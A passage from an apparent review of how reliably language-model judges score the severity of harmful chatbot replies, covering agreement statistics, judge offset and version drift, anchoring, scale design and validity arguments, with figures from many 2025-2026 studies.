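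No judge passed both tests on every criterion. When rating the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.05 on the first statistic, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92. In a follow-up on dialogues, more detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Moving from three levels to five improved marginal reliability, but moving to seven brought no consistent gain. This is some reason to prefer a rubric with five well-described levels to one with ten vague ones, though the experiment would need repeating with ratings of harm.

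The first statistic does not detect a uniform shift in scores, which matters for thresholds. If a new wording raised every score by one level, the same cases would still be grouped together, but the number of flags could rise sharply. Only the β values would show the shift. A judge can also pass both tests while consistently measuring the wrong property.

### Agreement on severity levels

Few studies check a judge's severity levels against levels chosen by people. In *MHSafeEval*, the safety test for AI counsellors, the judge scored dialogues from 1 to 5, but the two experts who checked 100 of them only answered whether each was harmful. With scores of 2 or more counted as harmful and neutral verdicts left out, the published agreement, precision and recall imply these counts:

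| | Expert A: harmful | Expert A: not harmful | Expert B: harmful | Expert B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 2 or more | 75 | 5 | 63 | 14 |
| Judge: 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The judge agreed with expert A on 87% of the dialogues (kappa 0.33), with expert B on 80% (kappa 0.39), and with the two experts' combined verdict on 78% (kappa 0.34). *MHSafeEval* describes this as strong alignment, but a judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with expert A more often, on 90%. The real judge did poorly on harmless dialogues, recognising only four of the nine that expert A considered harmless and nine of the 23 that expert B did. The check also can't show whether a 4 is worse than a 3, because nobody asked the experts about that.

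Reliability looks worse when a second judge is added. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rescored the counsellors' replies that GPT-4o-mini had scored, and the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on which model played the counsellor. *MHSafeEval* attributes the disagreement to real differences in how the counsellors behaved. Those differences might explain why the agreement rate varies between counsellors, but they can't explain why the judges disagreed about the same replies.

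Some of these cases are hard even for the experts, who disagreed most when a counsellor did harm by leaving something unchallenged. In one example, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counsellor asks what makes the client feel that way without correcting the claim. The example illustrates a severity of 2, which is exactly at the threshold.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) provides a much larger comparison. It rates factual errors on nine levels, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for confident fabrication, in steps of 0.5. Two judges from a pool of eight scored each answer. On the 60,568 answers that received both scores, linear weighted kappa was 0.29, and quadratic weighted kappa and the ICC were both 0.37. Three people rated 519 answers without seeing the judges' scores, and their single-rater ICC was 0.66.

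The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because Wang chose the 519 answers to cover the whole range of severity, and a wider range raises the ICC. The errors in the middle of the scale are harder to excuse. A manual audit found that 33.5% of the judges' scores of 2.0 were too high, compared with 13.7% for the human raters.

Averaging the scores of several judges improves reliability. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided their errors are independent. Two judges at 0.374 give about 0.54, which matches the figure Wang reports for the averaged scores. By the same formula, it would take ten judges to match the 0.85 that the three people achieved together, and probably more in practice, because language models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

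Using fewer levels can destroy information the scores are meant to provide. Wang ranked 21 models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity increases. Merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) reports the best agreement between judges. It studies how readily models with public weights help with harms such as human trafficking and surveillance. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 scored the same 140 replies from 1 to 5 for the quality of the harmful guidance. Their scores matched exactly on 63.0% of replies and were within one level on 97.8%. When the scores were split at 3, the level at which Bugaud counts a reply as compliance, agreement was 94.9% and kappa was 0.90. No people scored the replies, so these figures measure only how well the two judges agree with each other.

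The result is also specific to the threshold of 3 that Bugaud used. The judges gave different scores to 37% of the replies, but only about 5% got scores on different sides of that threshold. The other disagreements, about 32% of replies, must have crossed at least one of the three other boundaries between levels, so at least one of those boundaries split the judges on more than 10% of the replies, twice as many as the threshold of 3 did. Moving the threshold also changes the compliance rate a lot in this study. For requests to exploit workers, the rate was 66.7% at a threshold of 2, 49.7% at 3 and 5.7% at 4.

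### Why the middle is harder

Giovanny and colleagues give the clearest example of a high coefficient despite poor agreement in the middle of the scale. They planted false statements in conversations, such as that Kyoto is the capital of Japan, and rated from 1 to 5 how completely a model adopted them. The scale works like a severity scale, though it doesn't measure harm. A 1 means the falsehood had no effect, and a 5 means the model invented new justifications for it. A human reviewer checked the automatic labels on 120 replies. Kappa was 0.80 unweighted, 0.92 with linear weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights.

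But the reviewer changed 15 of the 19 labels at level 4 and only one other label, from 2 to 1. Agreement was 98% at level 1 and 97% at level 5.

The same effect occurs here as with the two imaginary nurses. Most replies were at one end of the scale or the other, and 15 of the 16 corrections moved a label by just one level. The average squared difference between the two sets of labels was about 0.16, compared with around 5 for random labelling. The quadratic kappa is correct as a summary of all 120 replies, but readers can learn very little from it about level 4.

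With a threshold of 4, seven of the 19 replies should not have been flagged, because the reviewer moved them down to 3 or 2. With a threshold of 5, the automatic labels would have missed eight replies that the reviewer moved up.

The study's main text describes the review as independent, but its appendix explains that the reviewer worked from the automatic labels, with instructions to score each reply afresh. The reviewer also knew which model had written each reply. People who see a proposed label tend to stay close to it, so the overall agreement is probably too high, especially on the yes-or-no question of whether the model had adopted the falsehood. The reviewer didn't change any labels on that question, and Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that deference could explain the perfect agreement. The problem at level 4 is harder to dismiss, since a reviewer inclined to accept the labels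 still rejected 79% of the level 4 labels.

It makes sense that the middle levels are harder, because a case at level 3 can be scored too high or too low, while a case at level 1 or 5 can be wrong in only one direction and is often far from any boundary. Rubrics also often separate the middle levels with words such as "minor" and "significant". Giovanny and colleagues found two comments in which their reviewer described much the same behaviour but gave different scores, a 2 and a 3.

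Agreement can be good even at a threshold in the middle of the scale, as it was at 3 in Bugaud. But a team can't tell from an overall coefficient whether agreement is good at its own threshold. It needs the kappa for "flagged or not flagged" at that threshold, from a sample with plenty of cases just above and below it. A random sample of 100 conversations, nearly all of them harmless, might contain only two or three such cases.

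### Do judges agree with people as well as people do?

Researchers often defend model judges by comparing them with human raters. They argue that a judge can replace a person if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This standard is more sensible than perfect agreement, which people don't achieve either. But the argument depends on whether the comparison is fair, the human raters are good enough for the task, and the judge's mistakes are no more harmful than theirs.

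In a typical example from Huang and colleagues, six people, working in pairs, decided whether 90 chatbot replies broke a given rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 between the people. These figures are close, but with only 90 replies, sampling error alone puts the human figure anywhere between about 0.62 and 0.90, by the usual approximation. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, so a different choice of annotators could have led to a different conclusion.

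The gap was wider in a second study with 180 new replies. The people reached 0.73, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.65, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.59 and GPT-5.4 0.44. Claude had an advantage because Huang and colleagues had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of the rules.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. They turned case descriptions from the clinical literature into 16 user messages and collected replies from four models. Two human raters answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion, making 448 judgments each. The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with that consensus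 at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56.

The two figures measure different things. Gemini's is its agreement with a consensus reached through discussion, while the human figure is the agreement between two people before they discussed the cases. Suppose each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If their discussion then removes all the errors, a judge as good as one person will agree with the consensus on 90%. A judge that agrees with it on only 82% matches the human figure but makes almost twice as many mistakes as either person. Real discussions don't remove every error, so the actual difference is smaller, but a judge as good as a person should still agree with the consensus more often than two people agree with each other. A fair comparison would be between the judge and each person's original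 answers, or between a third person and the consensus.

The quality of human ratings depends on who the raters are and what they are rating. The two raters in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. In the second study by Huang and colleagues, people had a kappa of only 0.47 on whether a chatbot was imitating human speech by using fillers or an overly casual tone, so a judge that matched them would meet a low standard.

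Hospitals can check triage decisions against what later happens to patients. If two nurses agree that a patient with chest pain can wait, and the patient later needs intensive care, the hospital can discover that both underestimated the urgency (undertriage). Measuring only the agreement between the nurses would miss this error. Most users of model judges can't check their human standard this way, because when two raters wrongly agree that a conversation is harmless, there is usually no later event that reveals the mistake.

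The argument is weakest on the kinds of mistakes that judges make. The kappas from Huang and colleagues for four of their rules show why:

| Rule against | Between people | Judges with people | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Tactics that prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.38 to 0.66 |
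| Imitating human speech | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.24 to 0.55 |

The figures for people are rough because they rest on only 20 replies per rule. In the flattery row, the three judges agree well with each other, and so do the people, but the judges and the people often disagree. The judges seem to apply a similar standard for flattery, one that differs from the human standard. A team that only checked one judge against another would miss this, because it would see a kappa of up to 0.82.

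Voting also helps less when judges share the same mistakes. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the consensus, slightly below Gemini's 0.75. In Dev and colleagues' study of AI agent transcripts, the best group of three judges was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the best single judge. A single judge that misreads a sentence of the rubric may do so in every conversation it scores, whereas a team of ten human reviewers will not all misread it in the same way.

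The argument can still succeed for particular questions. In the psychosis study, Gemini agreed perfectly with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. A company could reasonably leave that question to Gemini and check a sample periodically. The three judges together reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, so the company would still need people to read replies for that.

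## Judge offset and drift: the same ranking at different levels

Two judges can rank a set of conversations in the same order and still disagree about how bad each one is. Judge offset is a judge's systematic tendency to score higher or lower than the reference. Drift is a change in a judge's scores for the same cases, over time or between versions of the model. Researchers often choose judges by how well their scores correlate with human scores, but this correlation can be high even when the offset is large.

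### Why correlation misses a shift

The usual (Pearson) correlation between human scores *x* and judge scores *y* is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the mean scores, so the formula uses only distances from the mean. If a judge adds 2 to every score, its mean also rises by 2 and the distances stay the same. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the cases, so changes that preserve their order don't affect it.

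In an example from Lyu and Thompson's *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), someone with paralegal experience rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means acceptable. A model judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1, but the person accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. The intraclass correlation, which counts a difference in strictness as error, is only 0.24.

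Real judges differ almost as much. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings by workers with experience in the relevant occupation. All 33 predicted better than chance which of two answers a worker preferred. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the share each judge accepted ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Even a judge with nearly the right mean can get the rate wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's scores averaged only 0.12 points above the workers' on a nine-point scale, but it accepted about 78% of the answers because its scores clustered near the threshold.

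A shift in scores doesn't change a ranking if it affects every item equally. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents respond to computer break-ins, used three judges. The GPT judge was stricter than the Claude and Gemini judges, but it was stricter with every agent, so the ranking of the agents did not change. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, rewording the judge's prompt changed the level of the scores but barely changed their order, with rank correlations above 0.9.

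A fixed threshold has no such protection. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, a one-point difference between two judges changed the share of conversations flagged from 16% to 6%.

To correct for offset, a team has to compare the judge's scores with human scores on the same kind of material, because it can't assume that model judges are generally harsh or generally lenient. In Lyu and Thompson's study, 29 of the 33 set-ups scored below the workers on average. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of risk assessments of merchants, five judges scored an average of 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts.

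### An expert check of harm scores

The most relevant comparison of this kind for harm is in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how far language models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. GPT-4o-mini judged 12 commercial models on two scales from 0 to 100. The harm scale rates how complete, practical and novel a model's dangerous answer is, so in the terms used above it measures actionability and added capability more than severity. The defence scale rates how well a model resists increasing pressure over five rounds, and a higher score means a safer model.

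Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 answers for harm and 50 dialogues for defence, without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models.

| | Harm | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts (ICC) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Rank correlation, judge with experts | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experts' mean score | 42.0 | 58.7 |
| Judge's mean score | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Judge offset | +18.4 | +23.8 |

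The experts agreed closely, and the judge roughly matched their ranking. But its scores were far too high on both scales, so it overstated both the danger of the answers and how well the models resisted pressure. One expert was stricter than the other two, averaging 36.3 on harm against 43.7 and 46.1. After Jin and colleagues rescaled that expert's scores, the judge's offset on harm shrank to 15.4, so the expert's strictness explains only a small part of the offset.

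Subtracting 18.4 from every harm score would correct the mean but not the individual scores, because the offset depends on how harmful the answer is. The judge's median excess was 31.7 points for answers that most of the experts called safe, 25.5 for borderline answers, and 2.3 for unsafe ones.

Suppose the experts would flag answers at 50 or above, and a company applies the same threshold to the judge's scores. The table adds the median excess to three invented expert scores:

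| Experts' verdict | Experts' score | Judge's score | Judge's score minus 18.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 25 | 56.7 | 38.3 |
| Borderline | 40 | 65.5 | 47.1 |
| Unsafe | 65 | 67.3 | 48.9 |

The experts would flag only the last answer, but the judge flags all three. After the constant is subtracted, the judge flags none, which removes two false alarms but misses the one dangerous answer. At the median excess, an unsafe answer would need an expert score of at least 66.1 to remain flagged after the subtraction.

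Any judge that separates cases poorly would produce some of this pattern. A judge that gave every answer a 60 would score far above the experts on safe answers and close to them on dangerous ones. A more flexible correction could map each judge score to the expert score that usually goes with it, but it could do little for the last two rows, where the judge gave almost the same score to answers the experts placed 25 points apart. The errors on single answers are also large. Jin and colleagues estimate that 95% of the judge's harm scores lie between 14 points below and 50 points above the experts' mean.

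On defence, the offset is largest for unsafe dialogues, where it does the most damage. The judge's scores exceeded the experts' by a median of 3.5 points for dialogues the experts called safe, 33.2 for borderline ones and 46.0 for unsafe ones. If a model gave way and the experts scored the dialogue at 30, the judge would typically give it about 76.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge can rank models but not measure absolute risk. In their study, the 12 models' average harm scores, counting only the answers in which a model complied, range from 69.3 to 78.0. A correction fitted to the experts' scores lowers this range to 51.5–56.1. If a regulator set a limit of 60, all 12 models would exceed it before the correction and none would after it.

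Even the ranking calls for some caution, because the judge's offset varied by developer. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges, but answers from the other model families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. The difference is about 5 to 6.5 points, while the best and worst models are less than 9 points apart. Subtracting this difference would move GPT-5.4 from the fifth most harmful of the 12 models to the eighth or ninth.

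### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model belongs to the same family as the model that Choi and colleagues used to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of the judge's prompt. It gives the case, the question, the judge and the level of the scale a term each:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − λ_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a judge gives a case level *k* on some question, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the level just below. The four terms are:

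- θ_n, the **case** term, which says how severe case *n* is;
- δ_i, the **item** term, which says how severe a case must be before raters tend to give high levels on question *i*;
- λ_j, the **judge** term, which says how reluctant judge *j* is to give high levels;
- τ_k, the **category step**, which says how much harder it is to reach level *k* than level *k* − 1.

Suppose a case has θ = 2, the question has δ = 1 and the step has τ = 0.5. For a judge with λ = 0, θ − δ − λ − τ is 0.5, so when choosing between the two levels, the judge picks the higher one 62% of the time. For a more reluctant judge with λ = 1, the result is −0.5 and the judge picks the higher level 38% of the time. The judge term λ is thus a form of judge offset with the sign reversed, since a high λ means low scores.

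The model assumes that λ is the same for every case and every question. If λ varies in real scores, researchers can add terms to find out where. The model would fit poorly if the offset shrank as answers got worse, as it does in *FUSE*.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful or insulting to whether it calls for violence or mass killing. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

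Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from the human answers and another from the models' answers. The two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, and spaced the questions about respect, attacks and insults similarly. But the models' scale placed the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further up, so the models needed a more extreme comment before they would agree that these applied. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both the human raters and the models saw a call for violence, but 75% of the humans also saw a call for mass killing, compared with 11% of the models.

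Sachdeva and Boudol then placed the models on the human scale, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median person did. But relative to its own average, each model answered yes too often to the general question "is this hate speech?", and most answered yes too rarely to the most extreme questions. They suggest that the models read the extreme questions literally but apply the general label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. A moderation team that corrected the models for their average tendency to give hateful ratings would make them miss even more calls for violence.

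The offset also depended on whom a comment was about. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall offset would predict, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. A single threshold would therefore protect the two groups unequally. Putting the genocide question first also made most models less likely to give high ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, it reduced the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels by a factor of 1.84.

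Separately, the models' values of τ for the category steps were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. On a question with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", τ should rise from step to step, because it should take a worse comment to get "strongly agree" than "agree". When two neighbouring steps are reversed, the level between them is not the most likely answer for any comment. As comments become more violent, a judge's most likely answer might jump from "disagree" straight to "strongly agree".

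Agreement statistics don't reveal this. The nine models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the violence question, which is quite high, because judges whose scores all jump at the same comments agree with each other. The questions may be partly at fault, since the human scale also works better when these three questions are reduced to yes or no. Either way, a threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" on the violence question would mean little.

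Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less ready to rate content as hateful (correlation 0.52). A company that replaces its judge with a newer, more capable model may therefore see fewer flags even if its users' behavior has not changed.

### Offset and drift across 12 judges

The fullest study of offset concerns school essays, not harm. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges from four companies score 2,377 essays, at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for a national exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and the rest were in English. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the full data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Researchers studying harm scores can use the same methods to measure offsets, but they can't assume the offsets will be the same size.

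On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. The 219-point gap between them is more than a fifth of the scale. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, and the strictest (0.53) correlated slightly better than the most lenient (0.50). Comparing the two judges by correlation alone would not reveal the gap in their average marks.

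Two trained raters had marked each of the English essays, and their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale. The average marks of the strictest and most lenient model judges differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. The extremes of 11 judges will lie further apart than two people, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the judges' offsets still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

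Offset also changed with the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Some of this is an artefact, because the essays with the highest marks include some that a human marker overrated by chance, and a judge tends to score those lower. To check, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. A team would need to test its judge on its own material to know whether the judge exaggerates mild cases and understates severe ones, or does the opposite.

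Running a judge several times does little about any of this. For the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli divided the variation in scores by its source:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between topics | 60.2% |
| Judge offset | 16.7% |
| Judges differing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Variation between runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the error in the last row. If an essay deserves 640 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores it 189 points too low on average, averaging a hundred runs will give a steady estimate of 451. Most judges were already consistent after a single run, but on three of the four sets of English essays, the two trained raters' scores were closer to each other than even the best judge's scores were to one of theirs.

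The judges also changed between versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

| Change of model | Shift in mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. They went in different directions, even within one model family, as the two Sonnet updates show. A shift of 133 points is about 13% of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If a harm judge's scores fell by that much after an update, a chart of average severity would show a sudden improvement that day, even though the conversations were no safer.

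Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift only the scores. A team that tracks only agreement might therefore notice a change, but it would not learn whether scores had gone up or down, or by how much. Companies that rent a model can't always keep the old version. Amazon's hosting service withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study.

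### Anchoring and monitoring

Sunkavalli also tested two remedies, in analyses added after the main plan was fixed. In one, called anchoring, people score a sample of cases, and the team calculates the judge's average difference from their scores and subtracts it from all the judge's later scores. Before anchoring, the judges' typical error on new essays (the root mean square error) was 191 points. Ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160. Most of the reduction came from the first ten essays. The error was still large with 100 because anchoring removes a judge's average offset but not its disagreements about particular essays.

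The effect is clearer at a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After anchoring on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Total wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, which is still far too many for a judge that works alone.

A harm judge that scores too low can leave severe conversations unflagged. Anchoring would catch many of them but also cause more false alarms. Whether anchoring is worthwhile depends on how rare severe conversations are and how serious each kind of error is.

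An anchor also holds only for the setting the team measured it in. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones for the same essays, the offset changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. A harm team that rewrites its rubric, or moves from chat conversations to coding agents, should expect to anchor again.

The other remedy is to monitor for drift by scoring a fixed set of cases with the old and new versions of the judge, then testing whether the average change differs from zero. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift between the two Claude Opus versions, needed about 100 essays.

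The change from one version to the next had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays. The average change over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points (the standard deviation divided by √20), which is small enough to make a shift of 133 points obvious but not a shift of 19. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to about 5 to 10 points.

Harm scores need a more carefully chosen set, with several cases at each level and extra ones just above and below the threshold. Twenty random conversations would mostly be harmless and score 1 with either version of the judge, so the monitor could miss a large change at the severe end. The monitor needs no new human ratings, since it only compares the judge with its earlier version, and computing time is cheap. Sunkavalli's entire audit, with more than 110,000 requests, cost about $460. The main expense for harm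 would be the expert scores needed to anchor the judge again after the monitor detects a change.

### Bunched scores

A judge may also use only part of its scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared judges on 15 essays from the Thai bar exam, which they could mark in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two different marks, 3.5 and 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it had apparently read the essays properly and then sorted them into something like pass and fail. If a harm judge behaved this way, every threshold from 4 to 7.5 would flag the same items, and a threshold of 8 would flag none. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 would therefore not reduce a team's workload.

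More often, scores pile up at one end. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the Qwen judges gave most mathematical solutions close to 10 out of 10, while the GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found the same crowding near the top in 12 judges that rated the quality of chatbot responses. The responses came in pairs, and GPT-4 had already picked the better one in each. The judges saw one response at a time. The results for Llama 3 70B show how often it could not tell the two apart:

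| Scale | Better response scored higher | Tie | Better response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale reduced ties by about 15 percentage points. About 11 of those points became correct decisions and 4 became wrong ones, so the extra levels added some information and some noise.

Harm scores will usually cluster at the low end, which is fine if most conversations are harmless. Clustering among the severe cases is a problem. If a judge gives 200 conversations a 9 and the team has time to read only 50, the team can't use the scores to choose which 50.

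Girrbach and colleagues suggest a way to recover finer distinctions. Before a model writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible number, and the average of the numbers weighted by these probabilities can serve as the score:

S = Σ n × p(n)

Suppose a judge would give two conversations a 7, but its probabilities are 60% for 7 and 40% for 8 on the first, and 60% for 7 and 40% for 6 on the second. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives 7.4 and 6.6, which separates the two conversations and gives the same result on every run. In the tests on response quality, weighted scores usually matched or beat ordinary ones at picking the better response, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. But the method needs the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It also doesn't correct the offset, because if all of a judge's probabilities are shifted two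 levels too high, their average is also two levels too high.

### The number of scale points

The choice of scale can shift a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numeric scales and converted the results to a range from 0 to 100. In 14.2% of cases, the score differed by more than 10 points from the one given on a scale from 0 to 5. That average includes unusual scales such as 0.74 to 1.48, where 24% of scores moved that far, but the paper's counts imply about 10% for an ordinary scale from 0 to 10. Some of these changes may be normal variation between runs. The effect was larger for tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, than for checking mathematical answers, and rating harm is more like rating writing.

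Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked which grading scale brings model scores closest to human scores. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on three scales. All raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in range. Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the average human score and the average model score.

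| Scale | All 150 items | Toxic language (25 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

The scale from 0 to 5 did best overall and on toxic language, the type of item closest to harm. The differences are small, though, and with 25 items the gap on toxic language could easily be chance. The best scale also varied with the task, with 0 to 10 working best for open-ended questions and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. These results mildly support using a short scale, and more strongly support keeping the same scale throughout a project. A team that doubles its old 0 to 5 scores to fit a 0 to 10 scale can't assume that the judge would have given those scores on the new scale, so it should rescore the old cases before comparing them with new ones.

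## Validity: whether the score measures harm

A judge whose scores are consistent and right on average may still be measuring something other than harm, such as how rude a text sounds. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of harm severity for a stated use. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test that produces it. Michael Kane, an educational testing specialist, later proposed writing out the interpretation as an argument and checking each step. On this view, a harm judge's validity depends on the use. For example, a team may have good evidence that its scores can sort transcripts for reading, but none that they can justify suspending someone's account.

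The American professional standards for educational and psychological testing list five kinds of evidence:

- **Content:** whether the rubric and the cases cover the whole construct and nothing else.
- **Response process:** whether the judge reaches its score by considering what the rubric asks about.
- **Internal structure:** whether the levels and sub-scores relate to each other as the construct implies.
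- **Relations to other variables:** whether the score goes up and down with things related to severity and ignores things that are not.
- **Consequences:** what happens because people use the score.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar list of seven kinds of validity to people who test AI systems. The list has separate entries for several relations between a score and other variables, such as whether the score predicts later events. It also adds "face validity", which means only that the scores look reasonable.

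Content validity is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read 160 "harmful" requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% for attacks in this category, which is less alarming given that most of the requests were borderline or allowed.

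Failed or blocked judgments can remove the most harmful cases from the data, which makes the average of the remaining scores too low. In a first experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had to drop three OpenAI models as judges because content filters blocked the material.

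A judge's written reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies of these explanations have measured whether they are coherent or stable, but not whether they reflect what produced the score.

In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech study, models answered a questionnaire that other researchers had already validated with human raters. The models' answer levels for the worst content came out in the wrong order, which is a weakness in internal structure. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that validity established for people may not transfer to models that answer the same questions.

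### The argument from rubric to action

Written out in Kane's manner, the usual case for acting on a harm score has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The rubric captures severity.
2. Experts apply the rubric correctly.
3. The judge reproduces the experts' scores.
4. Therefore the score measures severity.
5. Therefore the score may trigger action.

A rubric can measure the wrong thing, and a better judge will not fix that. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of AI agents working as a team. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but their question to the judge covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent was penalised for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the original scoring. The error was more common in one of the two conditions being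 compared, so it biased the result instead of just adding noise. A harm rubric would have the same flaw if it penalised a chatbot for quoting an insult while explaining why it hurts.

A rubric's wording alone can have a large effect on scores. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o use several published rubrics to score answers unrelated to the harmful request. Under a rubric that is vague about relevance, the highest-rated of three irrelevant answers averaged 4.4 out of 5. The highest average was 0.22 out of 1 under a rubric with an instruction to treat irrelevant answers as refusals.

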